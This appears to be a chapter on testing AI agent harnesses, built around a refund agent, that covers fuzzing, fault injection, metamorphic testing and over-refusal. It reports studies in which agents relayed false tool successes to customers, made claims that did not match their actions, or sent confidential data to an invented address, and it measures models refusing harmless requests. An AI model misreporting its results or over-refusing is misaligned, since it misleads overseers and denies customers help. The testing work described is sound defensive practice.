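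Kimi Code's developers wrote reusable helpers for testing the code that handles model output. Some build model replies with all the required fields, for a finished turn or a tool call. Fake models play back whole sequences of replies, and small local servers imitate the connection to the model provider. To test a new case, a developer changes one detail of a working setup. OpenClaw also has many test doubles (stand-ins for real components), but its developers built them mostly case by case, so each new test may require working out again what the surrounding components expect. This is a plausible explanation for differences in how well the two projects test this code, but it rests on only two projects, which also differ in other ways, since OpenClaw is five times as large and runs several agents together.

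Chen and colleagues describe a bug in Gemini-CLI that sometimes broke long sessions. The number of tool results in the conversation did not equal the number of tool calls, so the model provider rejected every further message. Tests with a fake model that accepts any conversation would never catch this bug, whereas a faithful fake would reject the mismatched conversation as the real provider does.

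A faithful test double supplies the kinds of input that the code under test could receive in practice, including incorrect ones, so the right double depends on where in the harness the test begins. A live model can omit the currency, so a test of the parser should include a reply without one. If the parser rejects such replies, a test of the payment code behind it should not use them, because they never reach that code.

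### Generating the missing tests

Xiong and colleagues also built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests for dependent code that existing tests miss. It prompts the model to follow the harness's contracts and lets it request the definition of any class or function it needs, for example to find out which fields a tool action must have.

The researchers compared HarnessTester with four general test generators, giving every tool two hours per project and the same inexpensive model, GPT-5 mini. On average, HarnessTester raised line coverage of the dependent code by 25.84 percentage points and branch coverage by 25.41. These gains were 76 and 85 percent larger than those of the best competing tool for each agent. Without contract support, HarnessTester's gains were about half as large. This is better evidence that contracts matter than the comparison of Kimi Code and OpenClaw.

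Finding real bugs proved harder. The researchers collected 250 bugs that developers had already fixed and that the tests at the time had missed. They gave each tool the faulty function without saying what was wrong with it. HarnessTester's tests exposed only 43 of the bugs, against 15 without contract support and 2 for the best general generators. Seven more of its tests seemed to expose a bug but were themselves wrong. One left out a required field and expected the harness to fill it in a way that was never guaranteed.

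HarnessTester's tests revealed 122 bugs in the latest versions of the agents, of which 88 were previously unknown. Developers confirmed 69 of those 88. Another 11 could not be confirmed because they were in Roo Code, whose repository no longer accepted reports.

One of the confirmed bugs was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. Its harness removes passwords and other secrets before saving a record of the agent's actions. The removal code handled text, dictionaries and simple lists but skipped lists inside other lists, so a secret in a table of form values was written to the saved file. The test needed a valid action with a nested list, a valid history around it and a check of the saved file to expose the bug. A refund agent with the same fault could leave a customer's card number in its saved record.

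## How are malformed inputs generated?

The Browser Use bug appeared only when a form value was a list inside another list, and few developers would think of typing that into a test. Fuzzing finds such inputs by generating them automatically, often hundreds a second, and recording how the program behaves. It works as a loop:

1. Start with a seed, an input that already works, such as a valid refund call.
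2. Change it, for example by flipping a bit, deleting a block of text or swapping a value.
3. Run the program on the changed input. For the refund harness, this means using a stand-in payment tool and no live model.
4. Observe whether the program crashed, which branches ran and whether it made a payment.
5. Keep the changed input as a new seed if it reached something new, and otherwise discard it.

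The fuzzer saves each input that makes the harness do something new, then changes that input further. Suppose a change deletes the currency from an input, and the harness runs a line that fills in a default. If no earlier input had reached that line, the fuzzer saves this one, and a later change to its amount may reach the code that converts between currencies. In the usual version, called coverage-guided fuzzing, the fuzzer saves an input if it exercises at least one branch that no saved input has, as Vikram explains in *Fuzzing with Agents?* (2026).

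Random mutation without that feedback is simpler to set up and suits software that reads raw bytes, such as the decoder for customers' photos, but it does badly on structured input. If the harness receives fifty random characters, it will almost certainly reject them as invalid JSON, and the test never reaches the code that handles amounts or currencies. Programs usually check input in stages, and a malformed input tests only the stages up to the one that rejects it, so useful malformed inputs are nearly valid. To test the currency check, for example, an input has to be valid JSON, name a real tool and contain an acceptable order number, with only the currency wrong.

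Grammar-based and schema-based generators build an input from a description of the format and break one rule on purpose, so the result is nearly valid. *Language-Based Protocol Testing* (2025) notes that a context-free grammar, a common way of describing a format, cannot express checksums, length fields or a requirement that two values match. If a refund total has to equal the sum of three item amounts, for example, the tester has to write that rule as code.

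A fuzzer can also combine structure with feedback. Vikram describes generators that make each random choice, such as which currency to use, by reading bytes from a string. The fuzzer changes the bytes, and the generator turns each changed string into a well-structured input. A weakness is that changing an early byte can alter every later choice and produce an unrelated input.

Coverage guidance works better on the harness and tools than on the model. A live model's responses vary between runs, so a newly reached branch may have nothing to do with the change the fuzzer made. Each live run also takes seconds and costs money. It is more practical to fuzz the harness and tools with prewritten model replies and to send the live model a smaller, chosen set of malformed inputs.

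### Ten tests from one schema

Suppose the refund tool's schema requires an order number (text of five digits), a currency from a short list and a positive amount with at most two decimals. It also permits a reason of up to 200 characters and no other fields. A valid call looks like this:

```json
{"order": "48213", "currency": "EUR", "reason": "arrived cracked", "amount": 40.00}
```

Breaking one rule at a time gives ten tests:

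| Violation | Change to the valid call | Fault the test could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Missing field | Leave out the currency | The harness fills in a default currency and pays |
| Empty value | Set the currency to empty text | The check confirms only that the field exists |
| Null | Set the currency to null | The harness crashes when it tries to read null as text |
| Extra field | Add "approved": true | A field outside the schema reaches the payment tool |
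| Wrong type | Set the amount to true | Python treats true as the number 1, so the harness pays 1 euro |
| Out of range | Set the amount to minus 40 | The call lowers the running total of refunds on the order |
| Over-long text | Give a reason of a million characters | The harness runs out of memory, or the database cuts the text without warning |
| Duplicate key | Give the amount twice, as 40 and 400 | The harness checks one amount and the payment service reads the other |
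| Bad encoding | Put a byte in the reason that is not valid UTF-8, the usual encoding for text | Decoding fails before the error-handling code starts |
| Truncation | Cut the call off after the 4 in 40.00 | A repair routine adds the missing bracket and the harness pays 4 euros |

In all ten tests, the harness should reject the call before the eligibility rules run, without calling the payment tool, and report to the model which field was wrong. The tester also has to send the unchanged call and confirm that it produces a payment. Boundary values give further tests for numeric fields.

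### Malformed messages to tool servers

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for exchanging messages between agents and tool servers. Developers usually build on its official libraries, so a check missing from a library may also be missing from every server built on it. *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the official Python and TypeScript libraries enforce the protocol's schema.

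Their program compared the constraints in the schema with the checks in each library. Wherever a check seemed to be missing, it built an input that broke the constraint, such as an out-of-range number or a malformed web address, and gave it to the library. The libraries accepted the bad input in 27 of 44 suspected cases. In one of these, the Python library accepted 1001 for a value that the schema limits to between 0 and 1. A language model also looked for violations of rules that the specification states only in prose. Only 5 of the 39 possible violations it reported were confirmed, so its findings needed checking against the running code.

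In total, the researchers confirmed 13 gaps in the Python library and 19 in the TypeScript one. The protocol's official test suite found none of them, and both libraries passed all 42 applicable checks. The suite mostly sends valid messages, so it had little chance of detecting missing validation.

A tester can also miss these gaps by using a standard client, which may block malformed messages. Sun and colleagues therefore tested 32 public servers with a raw client, which sends whatever the tester writes. All 32 accepted malformed web addresses in the descriptive data that opens a session. Of the 21 servers that supported requests for a resource, 15 rejected a malformed identifier in such a request, 5 looked it up and found nothing, and 1 accepted it. A bad address in descriptive data may be harmless, but a refund agent's developers can't assume that the library has checked every field. Schema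 enforcement by the model provider can also keep malformed calls from reaching the harness, so the tester has to insert them after the model.

A tool can also fail on input that satisfies its schema. For example, a file tool's schema may require only that a path be text, while its description limits access to a single folder. A path outside that folder might open without any error, so a fuzzer that checks only for crashes would miss the fault. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) uses tool descriptions to decide which values to try and which actions to treat as violations. Its fuzzer found verified bugs in 343 of 3,405 tools, across 118 of 273 MCP servers. If the refund tool's description allows refunds only to the original payment method, a test of that limit has to check where the money went.

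### Acceptable responses and failures

A generator supplies inputs but not verdicts. As Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-Based Test Generation*, a grammar defines which inputs are admissible but does not necessarily determine the expected outputs. For malformed input, the tester can usually choose from four acceptable responses:

- Reject the input and give the reason. This suits tool calls and unreadable files.
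- Ask the customer. This suits a message that breaks off before it names an order.
- Retry within a limit. This suits temporary faults, such as an order lookup that times out.
- Stop safely. The agent makes no further payments, records what it has already done and passes the case to a person.

Several of these may be right for the same input. If a photo won't open, the agent could ask for another copy or pass the case to a person, and a test should accept either. It should fail the agent for any of the following:

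| Failure | Example | Evidence in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | A missing bracket ends the run | An unhandled error, with no reply to the customer |
| Silent guess | The agent picks a currency that nobody gave | A value in the payment call that appears in no earlier input or record |
| Repeated side effect | The agent pays again after a timeout | Two payments for one request |
| Endless loop | The model keeps sending the same rejected call | More attempts than the limit allows |

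Silent guesses are the easiest to overlook because the run ends normally and the guess is often right. A tester can expose them by choosing inputs for which the usual guess is wrong. For example, if the harness assumes euros whenever the currency is missing, the test could use an order paid for in pounds.

### Damaged messages, files and notes

A customer's message can arrive empty, cut off halfway or garbled by a failed encoding conversion. It can also contain invisible characters, such as a zero-width character copied from a web page along with the order number 48213. An exact search for the pasted text then finds nothing. The harness can safely remove that character because it has no meaning in an order number.

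LatticeFlow AI's *Malformed Inputs*, a test set from a vendor of AI evaluation software, covers six kinds of damaged or awkward messages, including oversized text, keyboard mashing and requests buried in pasted data. It reports a request failure rate, which is the share of messages that produce no model output. It also reports a graceful handling rate, which is the share for which a judge model decides that the agent recovered the customer's real request or asked for clarification. In one of the vendor's examples, an assistant responds to gibberish by offering to help with a cancellation and asking for a booking reference. The reply is fluent and polite, but it counts as a failure to handle the message gracefully.

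The judge assesses how the reply engages with the message, not whether its facts are right, so someone testing a refund agent still has to check the trace for payments.

Malformed image files test both the decoder and the model. A tester can cut a file in half, give a PDF the ending ".jpg", or write a header that declares an image of 60,000 by 60,000 pixels. At three bytes per pixel, that image would need almost 11 gigabytes of memory, so the harness should check the declared size before decoding. A file cut in half can cause a less obvious error, because some decoders fill the missing part with grey and report no problem. If a customer requests a refund for a cracked kettle and the crack was in the missing half of the photo, the model may conclude that the kettle is intact and refuse the refund. The harness should tell the model that the file was incomplete, so that it can ask for a new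 one.

Truncation can also change the meaning of a text while leaving it readable. Suppose the agent's memory contains the note "Refund to the old card only if the bank transfer fails", and a length limit cuts it off after "card". The shortened note looks well formed, but the harness can detect the truncation by storing each note's original length and checking it when the note is loaded. Retrieved pages need a similar check, because a website may send a login form or an error page with a success status instead of the seller's return instructions.

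### Faults in tool results

Testers can damage tool results by fault injection, which means deliberately making a component fail or return wrong data. A small program sits between the harness and the tool, passes on each call and changes what comes back. For the refund agent, useful faults include these:

| Fault | What the stand-in tool does | What the test requires |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout before payment | Makes no payment and sends no answer | At most one payment after any retries |
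| Timeout after payment | Pays 40 euros and sends no answer | No second payment |
| Partial reply | Sends an order record that ends before the list of earlier refunds | No payment until the full record arrives |
| Stale data | Sends yesterday's record, without this morning's refund of 20 euros | Total refunds stay within the price |
| Schema change | Sends the price in cents, as 4000 | No refund above 40 euros |
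| False success | Reports a refund but makes no payment | No claim to the customer that the money has been sent |

The harness cannot determine which of the two timeouts occurred from the missing answer alone. A common solution is to attach a unique reference to each refund and reuse it on every retry, so the payment service can detect repeats. The test needs a stand-in for the payment service that handles these references the same way.

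Stale data and the price in cents are harder to detect because both can pass a type check. If the price of a 40-euro kettle is given as 4000, the price rule would allow a refund of 90 euros. A renamed field would be safer because the harness could at least detect the missing price.

False success occurs in real tools. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) catalogues reported faults, including five issues in which a tool logged an operation as successful although it had not produced the intended effect. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injected this fault and three kinds of wrong value into simulated retail and airline tasks. It tested five agent configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, in 1,191 runs with faults.

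The researchers created false success by blocking a change to a flight reservation while the tool still reported that the change had worked. In 101 of the 141 runs in the main analysis, the agent relied on the false report, for example by telling the customer that the flight had changed. In 57 of those 101 runs, the agent never looked at the reservation again. In 27, it saw the unchanged reservation only after relying on the report, and in 17, it relied on the report despite having already seen the unchanged reservation.

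The models differed widely. GPT-5.6 Luna read the reservation back before using the result in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false report only once, while DeepSeek V4 Pro never read it back and relied on the report every time. The design of the tool interface also mattered. When He and colleagues removed a cue to read the reservation back, runs with a read-back fell from 61 to 18 out of 115, and runs in which the agent relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115. For a payment, it would be safer to put the read-back in the harness, where it runs whichever model the team uses.

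The agent sometimes missed an error even after reading the evidence of it. In another test, the researchers moved a return flight to a date before the outbound flight. Both dates were in the same record, but the agent used the wrong return date in all 149 runs. Code that compared the two dates would have caught the error.

### Reaching a tool through the agent

Direct fuzzing shows which inputs break a tool, but not whether a customer's request would lead the agent to send them. *ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) tries to answer both questions. It reports that American Fuzzy Lop, a well-known general fuzzer, ran on one agent tool for several hours without finding any realistic examples.

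One method starts by fuzzing the tool directly. When an input causes an error, a language model writes a natural request that should lead an agent to use that input. The researchers then give the agent the request and check for the error. For example, a map tool accepts only inputs under 100 characters, but this limit isn't in its documentation. The fuzzer finds that a long address breaks the tool, and a request to find places near that address makes the agent trigger the same failure.

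The researchers tested 32 tools from LangChain, a framework for building agents, and 35 that they wrote themselves. ToolFuzz found 41 distinct runtime errors. A simpler method, asking GPT-4o to write requests that would break the tools, found 38, or 42 when GPT-4o could read the source code. ToolFuzz's advantage here was that it used far fewer requests, 3,297 compared with 28,824 for GPT-4o without the source code and 20,440 with it.

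ToolFuzz also detects wrong answers that cause no error. It sends the same request in several wordings and flags a case if the tool calls differ, the results differ and another model rates the answer implausible. In one example, a search for a grocery store near San Jose returned nothing, while a search for a supermarket there returned ten places. The method found 622 genuine failures, compared with 11 and 15 for the simpler approaches. The paper's headline claim of 20 times more erroneous inputs applies only to these wrong answers, not to runtime errors. A person still had to sort the results, because 46 percent of the flagged cases were false alarms.

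Rewriting the documentation raised an agent's success rate on a set of file-management tasks from 22.2 to 30.1 percent. When GPT-4o rewrote it using the failures ToolFuzz found, the rate reached 33.4 percent, so those failures explain only part of the gain. These experiments used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and newer models may cope better with vague documentation. It still makes sense to fix the documentation before testing recovery from faults, to avoid spending effort on failures that a clearer description would prevent. *PALADIN* (2025), a study of how agents recover from failing tools, makes the same point.

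### Hand-written and model-written generators

Writing a good generator by hand takes a lot of work, but coding agents can now do much of it. Vikram had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 write input generators for seven Java libraries and compared them with generators people had written for earlier research. Each generator took at most an hour to write, cost an average of $7.54 to $12.84 depending on the set-up, and then ran for three hours.

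On four of the seven libraries, at least one set-up covered significantly more branches than the human-written generator. The largest gain, 148 percent, was on a compression library, but the human-written generator there produced only random bytes. On a library that reads compiled Java files, the agent's generators covered 54 percent fewer branches than the human-written one, which used the library's own functions to build valid files. The agent's generators wrote raw bytes that the library often rejected early.

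Coverage guidance raised the coverage of the human-written generators by 40 percent on average but made no significant difference for the agent's generators. A generator that already has the input format built in gains less from feedback. However, the experiment measured branch coverage rather than bugs found, and a generator designed to produce valid inputs may rarely test how a program rejects invalid ones. To test the refund tool, such a generator would need a second step that corrupts the calls it produces.

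Language models can also write tests with malformed inputs. In *LLM-Based Robustness Testing of Microservice Applications*, Tigulla and Vieira (2026) used seven kinds of prompt to have three open models write tests for two online shops, each built from many small services. Of the 42 combinations of prompt, model and shop, 38 produced usable runs, with 663 tests in total. The researchers counted any server error as a failure and defined a failure mode as a particular way of breaking a particular request. They identified 9 failure modes in one shop and 14 in the other, but the best runs triggered only 5 of the 9 and 8 of the 14.

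Changing the prompt exposed more failures than changing the model. One model found all 14 failure modes in the larger shop across three prompts, while the three models together found at most 9 with any one prompt. When the prompt listed exactly which violations to test, all the models triggered the same failures.

Rules without examples also led to a consistent mistake. When told to replace a value with null, the models sent an empty value and never left the field out. Empty and missing values caused different errors in the shop's code, so the refund schema needs separate tests for a missing, an empty and a null currency. One model wrote a set of tests that all passed because none checked for a server error, a flaw that mutation testing would expose.

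Prompts without a list of violations performed worst overall, but they found some failures that the more directed prompts missed, such as checking out with an empty cart. The values in that request can all be valid because the failure comes from the state of the shop.

The coverage figures need caution because Tigulla and Vieira ran each combination once and defined the failure modes from the errors their own tests caused. Reaching 14 out of 14 therefore does not mean that the shop had no other failure modes. Ten of the 14 also involved a checkout that relied on two services that failed on every input, so some of the errors may have been unrelated to the tests. Their finding about missing and empty fields is more reliable because it comes from the smaller shop, where they checked every failure against the source code.

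A short program is more reliable than a language model at generating inputs that violate each rule in the refund tool's schema. A language model is more useful for suggesting situations the schema does not describe, such as a refund call that arrives before the order lookup has finished.

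## How are valid but unexpected inputs generated, and what counts as the right response?

A customer who has bought two kettles can write "I want my money back for the kettle" without breaking any format rule. The model can turn that message into a refund call that satisfies the schema, but it has to guess which kettle the customer means. To test for this, testers need a set of such messages and must decide the right response to each.

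Unexpected messages to the refund agent can come from at least seven sources:

| Source | Example | Acceptable response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | A customer with two kettles asks for a refund on "the kettle" | Ask which order |
| Contradiction | The kettle never arrived, and here is a photo of the crack | Ask what happened, and pay nothing yet |
| Goal outside the agent's remit | The customer wants the seller's account closed | Explain that the agent can't do this, and pass on the complaint |
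| Rare phrasing | "The kettle has boiled its last" | Treat it as a report of a faulty kettle |
| Mixed languages | "Der Wasserkocher leaks, Geld zurück please" | Make the same decision as for the message in English |
| Change of mind | The customer asks for a refund, then for a replacement before the agent has paid | Make no refund |
| Unusual but legitimate case | The lid is missing, and the customer wants 10 euros back and will keep the kettle | Pay 10 euros, if the policy allows partial refunds |

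Someone who knows the refund policy should fill in the last column before the test runs. A tester who reads the agent's reply first may accept it just because it sounds reasonable.

Testing how an agent handles a user's change of mind requires a conversation of several messages. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana and Man, 2025) contains 2,835 task sequences in which users change their goal partway through. In the airline booking tasks, GPT-4o recovered from these changes 92.2 percent of the time and a Gemini model 48.6 percent. In the retail tasks, nearly all tool arguments were valid, but more than 80 percent of calls were redundant. Some redundant calls, such as order lookups, only waste a little time, but a repeated refund call may pay the customer twice.

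*Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar et al.) found that agents performed much worse when simulated users became slightly more impatient, incoherent or sceptical.

### Generating requests from tool parameters

Customers can phrase a request in endless ways, but the refund tool has only a few parameters. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *INTENTEST*, a paper that appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *TAI3*, use tool parameters to test what they call intent integrity, meaning that the agent does what the user wanted. A language model reads each tool's documentation and sorts the ways a user might specify each parameter into three categories:

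- Valid: the agent should carry out the request correctly.
- Invalid: the agent should reject the value or warn the user.
- Underspecified: essential information is missing, so the agent should ask for it.

The model then divides each category into equivalence classes, as a tester would for a rule-based component. Feng and colleagues call this semantic partitioning. For the refund amount on a 40-euro kettle, "the full price" would be valid, "60 euros" invalid and "something for my trouble" underspecified.

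A bill-paying tool with five parameters produced 25 partitions, of which ten were valid, ten invalid and five underspecified. For the payment date, 29 February in a leap year was valid and 30 February was invalid. The model then writes one realistic seed request for each partition.

The seeds cover every partition on the list, but a language model wrote the list under instructions not to create too many classes. Each seed also targets one parameter, so the method does not systematically test combinations such as an unclear amount on an order with an earlier refund.

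A smart lock tool shows how an agent can fail in each category. The tool can grant a guest permanent access or access between two set times. When a user asked for one hour of access the next morning, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini entered 29 February 2022, a date that doesn't exist. When a user asked for weekly access, which the tool does not support, the agent granted permanent access. When a user asked for access "tomorrow" without giving a time, the agent granted the whole day instead of asking.

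### Making the requests harder

A plainly worded seed may be too easy, so Feng and colleagues rewrite it:

1. A language model rewrites the seed to confuse the agent without changing what the user wants. A careful human reader should still be able to work out the meaning.
2. A model compares each new version with the original intent and discards any version that has changed it.
3. A small language model ranks the remaining versions by how hard the intended action is to predict from the request.
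4. The agent receives the five hardest versions, and the program compares its behaviour with the expected response.
5. If a version causes an error, the program saves a one-sentence description of the trick, provided it is new, for use on similar parameters.

For the ranking, the program treats the intended action as a series of tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, and adds up the logarithms of their probabilities:

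score = log P(a₁ | request) + log P(a₂ | request, a₁) + …

If the small model gives the whole intended action a probability of 0.5 for one version of the request and 0.01 for another, their scores are about −0.7 and −4.6. The agent receives the version with the lower score first. This saves money because scoring a request is much cheaper than running the agent on it.

One saved trick is to split an amount across two sentences so that the agent has to add the parts. A customer might ask for 25 euros for the cracked kettle and, a sentence later, 15 euros for its broken base. The agent should still refund 40 euros.

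Feng and colleagues, in their formal definition, look for a rewritten request that has the same intent but leads to a different series of tool calls. Failing an agent for any such difference would be too strict, because an agent that looks up the order twice and then pays the right amount has done nothing wrong. It is better to judge the agent against the expected response for each category.

### What the method found

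Feng and colleagues tested agents on 80 tool functions from finance, healthcare, smart homes, logistics and office work. Their baseline also rewrote requests and had five attempts per partition, but it only reflected on its last failure, without ranking or saved tricks. The results show the percentage of partitions in which each method exposed at least one error:

| Method | Valid | Invalid | Underspecified |
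|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.6 | 56.7 | 58.4 |
| Baseline with ranking | 60.8 | 61.2 | 59.9 |
| Baseline with saved tricks | 58.3 | 60.2 | 59.4 |
| Full method | 63.5 | 62.4 | 64.3 |

A partition counts as failed if the agent makes even one error in five deliberately confusing attempts, so an agent could fail in most partitions and still handle most customers correctly. These rates therefore don't measure how often agents fail on ordinary requests.

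The baseline exposed errors in more than half of the partitions. Ranking and saved tricks together added only 5.7 to 7.9 percentage points, though the gain ranged from 0.7 to 19.5 points for individual models and domains. The comparison leaves out the original seeds, so it doesn't show how many errors plain wording would have exposed.

The main experiments used small or inexpensive models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini. The method also exposed errors in stronger models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, but error rates for current models could be quite different.

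The researchers also tested two complete agents by hand with rewritten requests. Self-Operating Computer was supposed to answer a user's unread emails. It replied to an email the user had already read and told the sender that the user had decided to stay. Proxy AI, a commercial assistant, sent confidential financial projections to an address it had made up. Both emails were well formed, so a format check would have passed them.

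Existing test sets covered few of the partitions. Agent-SafetyBench, a set of agent safety tests, had 60 test cases for an email-sending tool, but they covered only 4 of the tool's 35 partitions. The researchers found no tests with invalid values in ToolEmu, another test set.

### Using real conversations and simulated customers

The refund tool has no parameter for closing a seller's account, so a generator that works from the tool's parameters is unlikely to produce that request. Traces from real use can supply it. The most useful traces are those where a customer had to rephrase a request, a staff member took over, or the marketplace later reversed a refund.

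To turn a trace into a test, the tester removes personal data, restores the order record as it was at the time and asks someone who knows the policy for the right response. The agent's recorded response can't be used as the answer because it may have been wrong. Traces also miss customers who never contacted the agent, and a new agent has no traces at all. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 26* recommends using both real and synthetic data and considering the limitations of synthetic data.

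A language model can produce synthetic cases by varying a seed, such as the cracked-kettle message. It could leave out the order number, mix in a second language or add a contradiction. It is best to make one change at a time, so that a failure is easier to explain.

For longer conversations, another model can play the customer, but this adds a source of error. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), two government AI safety institutes, tested three agents with simulated users and observed role reversal, in which the simulated user starts acting as the agent. If the simulated customer offers to look up an order, for example, the tester should discard the run because it does not test the agent on a realistic conversation.

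### Checking the final state

Every test needs an oracle, a way to judge whether the output is correct. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the expected output may be unknown, ambiguous or too expensive to obtain, a difficulty testers call the oracle problem.

A state-based check avoids much of the problem by comparing the database before and after the run. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tests agents this way on scheduling, travel, customer support and shopping tasks. For a flight booking, the check confirms that the reservation exists under the right passenger's name, regardless of the order in which the agent searched for flights.

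For the cracked kettle, the check should require one payment of 40 euros on order 48213 and no other changes to orders or payments. The second condition is easy to forget, but without it, a check on a travel-booking agent would pass if the agent made the expected reservation and also booked a second flight.

Some mistakes don't show up in the database. If the agent should ask which kettle the customer means, asking, refusing and doing nothing all leave the database in the same final state, so the test also has to examine the reply. An agent can also reach the right result after reading another customer's order, which only the trace would show. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI found that agents often completed a task while accessing unnecessary information or disclosing information to the wrong people.

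### Three metamorphic relations for the refund agent

A metamorphic relation is a rule about how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a given way. It lets a tester find errors without knowing the correct output for either input. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define it as an implication. For two inputs x₁ and x₂ and a system f:

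if R(x₁, x₂) holds, then S(f(x₁), f(x₂)) must hold

R relates the inputs and S relates the outputs. The tester changes a source input x₁ to produce a follow-up input x₂.

**A paraphrase must not change the amount.** The source message is "The kettle in order 48213 arrived cracked. Please refund it." The follow-up is "Order 48213: my kettle came with a crack in it and I'd like my money back." R is "x₂ means the same as x₁", and S is "the refund amounts are equal". If the agent refunds 40 euros for one message and 65 for the other, at least one refund is wrong. If it wrongly refunds 65 euros both times, the relation holds and the test misses the error, so the tester should also check one of the amounts against the order record.

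**Reordering documents must not change eligibility.** The model receives the order record, the seller's return page and a note from memory, and the agent should reach the same decision in all six possible arrangements. Since the order's age and refund status come from the marketplace's records, reordering can affect eligibility only by changing what the model concludes, for example if it stops treating the item as faulty when the seller's page comes last.

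Moving the delivery date past the return limit must change the agent's decision. Suppose a customer wants to return an unopened, working kettle to a store with a 30-day limit. The agent should refund the customer if the kettle arrived 12 days ago, but refuse if the tester changes only the delivery date, to 45 days ago. Using 30 and 31 days also tests the boundary.

The date relation is important because an agent that refuses everyone would satisfy the other two. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 papers, and the most common requirement was that the output stay the same. An agent that ignored its input would pass a test suite made up only of such relations.

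Gupta combines metamorphic relations with state-based checks, so a reworded request must lead to an equivalent final state. Agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 96.9 percent of the time with the original wording and 88.1 percent after changes such as paraphrasing, irrelevant details and corrections partway through. Agents using GPT-4o succeeded on 88.75 percent of the changed requests. The experiment covered only 20 tasks and two older models, so the size of the drop may not apply to current agents.

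### When the relation itself is wrong

A customer with a cracked 40-euro kettle writes, "I could keep it for 15 euros off," which asks for a refund of 15 euros. A careless paraphrase, "I could keep it for 15 euros", means that the customer would pay 15 euros in total and get 25 back. A test that expects the same refund for both messages would fail an agent that understood them and pass one that proposed 15 euros both times.

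The other two relations also have exceptions. The date relation holds only for items without a fault, since the 30-day limit does not apply to faulty ones. If the customer's message mentions that the kettle arrived last week, the tester must change that too, or the test will contain a contradiction. Reordering is safe for separate documents but not for chat messages, because "refund me" followed by "no, send a replacement" means something different in reverse order.

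Cho and colleagues measured how often such tests raise false alarms. They ran about 560,000 tests of 36 relations on three language models. On average, the outputs violated the relation in 18 percent of tests, with rates for individual relations ranging from 0 to 80 percent. They examined 937 violations by hand and found that about 60 percent were real faults. Most false alarms occurred because fixed relations are difficult to apply to natural language.

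Testing the refund agent avoids one source of error in that experiment. Cho and colleagues used a similarity score to estimate whether free-text answers meant the same thing, but a tester can compare two refund amounts exactly. A person should still check the paraphrase in every pair before the pair enters the test suite, because reviewing only the pairs that fail would miss the agent that wrongly proposed 15 euros for both messages. The tester also needs repeated runs to separate the effect of a paraphrase from ordinary variation between runs.

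### Reference systems and model judges

The Digital Transformation Agency also suggests comparing an AI system with a reference system, such as an earlier version or a manual process. A marketplace could give 500 past requests to both its current agent and a new version, then have staff review every case where the payments differ. This works well for finding what an update has changed, but it misses mistakes that both versions make. A difference may also mean the new version has corrected an old error.

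A model can judge things that are hard to check in code, such as whether the agent's question would help identify the right kettle. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI reported gaps in how automated judges interpreted agents' behaviour, and they also reported that some agents' claims did not match their actions. Code should therefore check the payment, and the judge should receive the agent's trace as well as its reply. The judge's agreement with people should be tested separately.

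### Refusing too much

A customer writes, "This kettle exploded like a bomb and nearly killed my cat." The agent should treat this as a report of a faulty item, but a model trained to avoid violent topics might refuse to help. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, and it is a validation failure, like any rejection of valid input.

*ORFUZZ* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a fuzzer for finding over-refusals, defined as refusals of harmless requests for safety reasons. The fuzzer starts with requests known to cause unnecessary refusals and changes them, for example by inserting alarming words or moving the request to a new setting. One change turns "How to end the python process?" into "How to kill the python process?". A judge model, trained on people's ratings, decides whether the request is harmless and whether the target model answered it. The fuzzer then favours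 the kinds of request and change that have worked best.

Each method generated 450 requests for each of five chat models:

| Method | Average share of requests causing over-refusal |
|---|---|
| ORFuzz | 6.98% |
| OR-Bench method | 1.91% |
| GPTFuzz, adapted from a tool for attacking models | 0.58% |
| Asking a model to write the requests directly | 0.40% |

ORFuzz's rate ranged from 1.33 percent on Phi-3.5 to 16 percent on Llama 3.1. Some of its advantage over the OR-Bench method may come from starting with harmless requests that models already refuse, whereas the OR-Bench method rewrites harmful ones.

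Zhang and colleagues also published a set of 1,855 requests, on which ten models had an average over-refusal rate of 63.56 percent. The rate is high partly because they included only requests that had already caused over-refusal in at least three of five models, all of which were among the ten. The set is useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often customers meet unnecessary refusals.

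People do not always agree on which requests are harmless. In a 20-person study by Zhang and colleagues, participants judged about half of a sample of supposedly harmless OR-Bench requests to be harmful. Refund requests are easier to judge because the policy determines who should be paid. A tester can take a valid claim, add words such as "bomb" or "killed" without changing the facts, and require the same refund. The tests should also check for refusals unrelated to safety, which ORFuzz leaves out, such as rejecting a missing-lid claim because the customer wants to keep the kettle.

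### Recording both kinds of error

A refund agent can make fewer wrong payments by refusing more people, so testers should record false acceptance and false rejection together. Some requests need a question first, so the agent has three possible responses:

| Right response | Agent pays | Agent refuses | Agent asks a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Correct | False rejection | Unnecessary question |
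| Refuse | False acceptance | Correct | Unnecessary question |
| Ask | False acceptance | False rejection | Correct, if the question is relevant |

The false acceptance rate is the share of requests that the agent paid, out of all those it should have refused or asked about. The false rejection rate is the share that it refused, out of all those it should have paid or asked about. Unnecessary questions need a separate count, because an agent that asked about every request would score zero on both rates.

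False acceptance and false rejection rates need separate denominators because a test suite usually contains a much higher proportion of bad requests than real traffic does. Suppose a stricter prompt lowers false acceptance from 8 to 2 percent but raises false rejection from 5 to 19 percent. Among 1,000 customers, 900 of whom should receive a refund and 100 of whom should not, wrong payments would fall from 8 to 2, while wrong refusals would rise from 45 to 171. A team that recorded only wrong payments would consider the new prompt an improvement and miss the 126 additional customers wrongly refused a refund.

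## How are adversarial inputs generated and varied?

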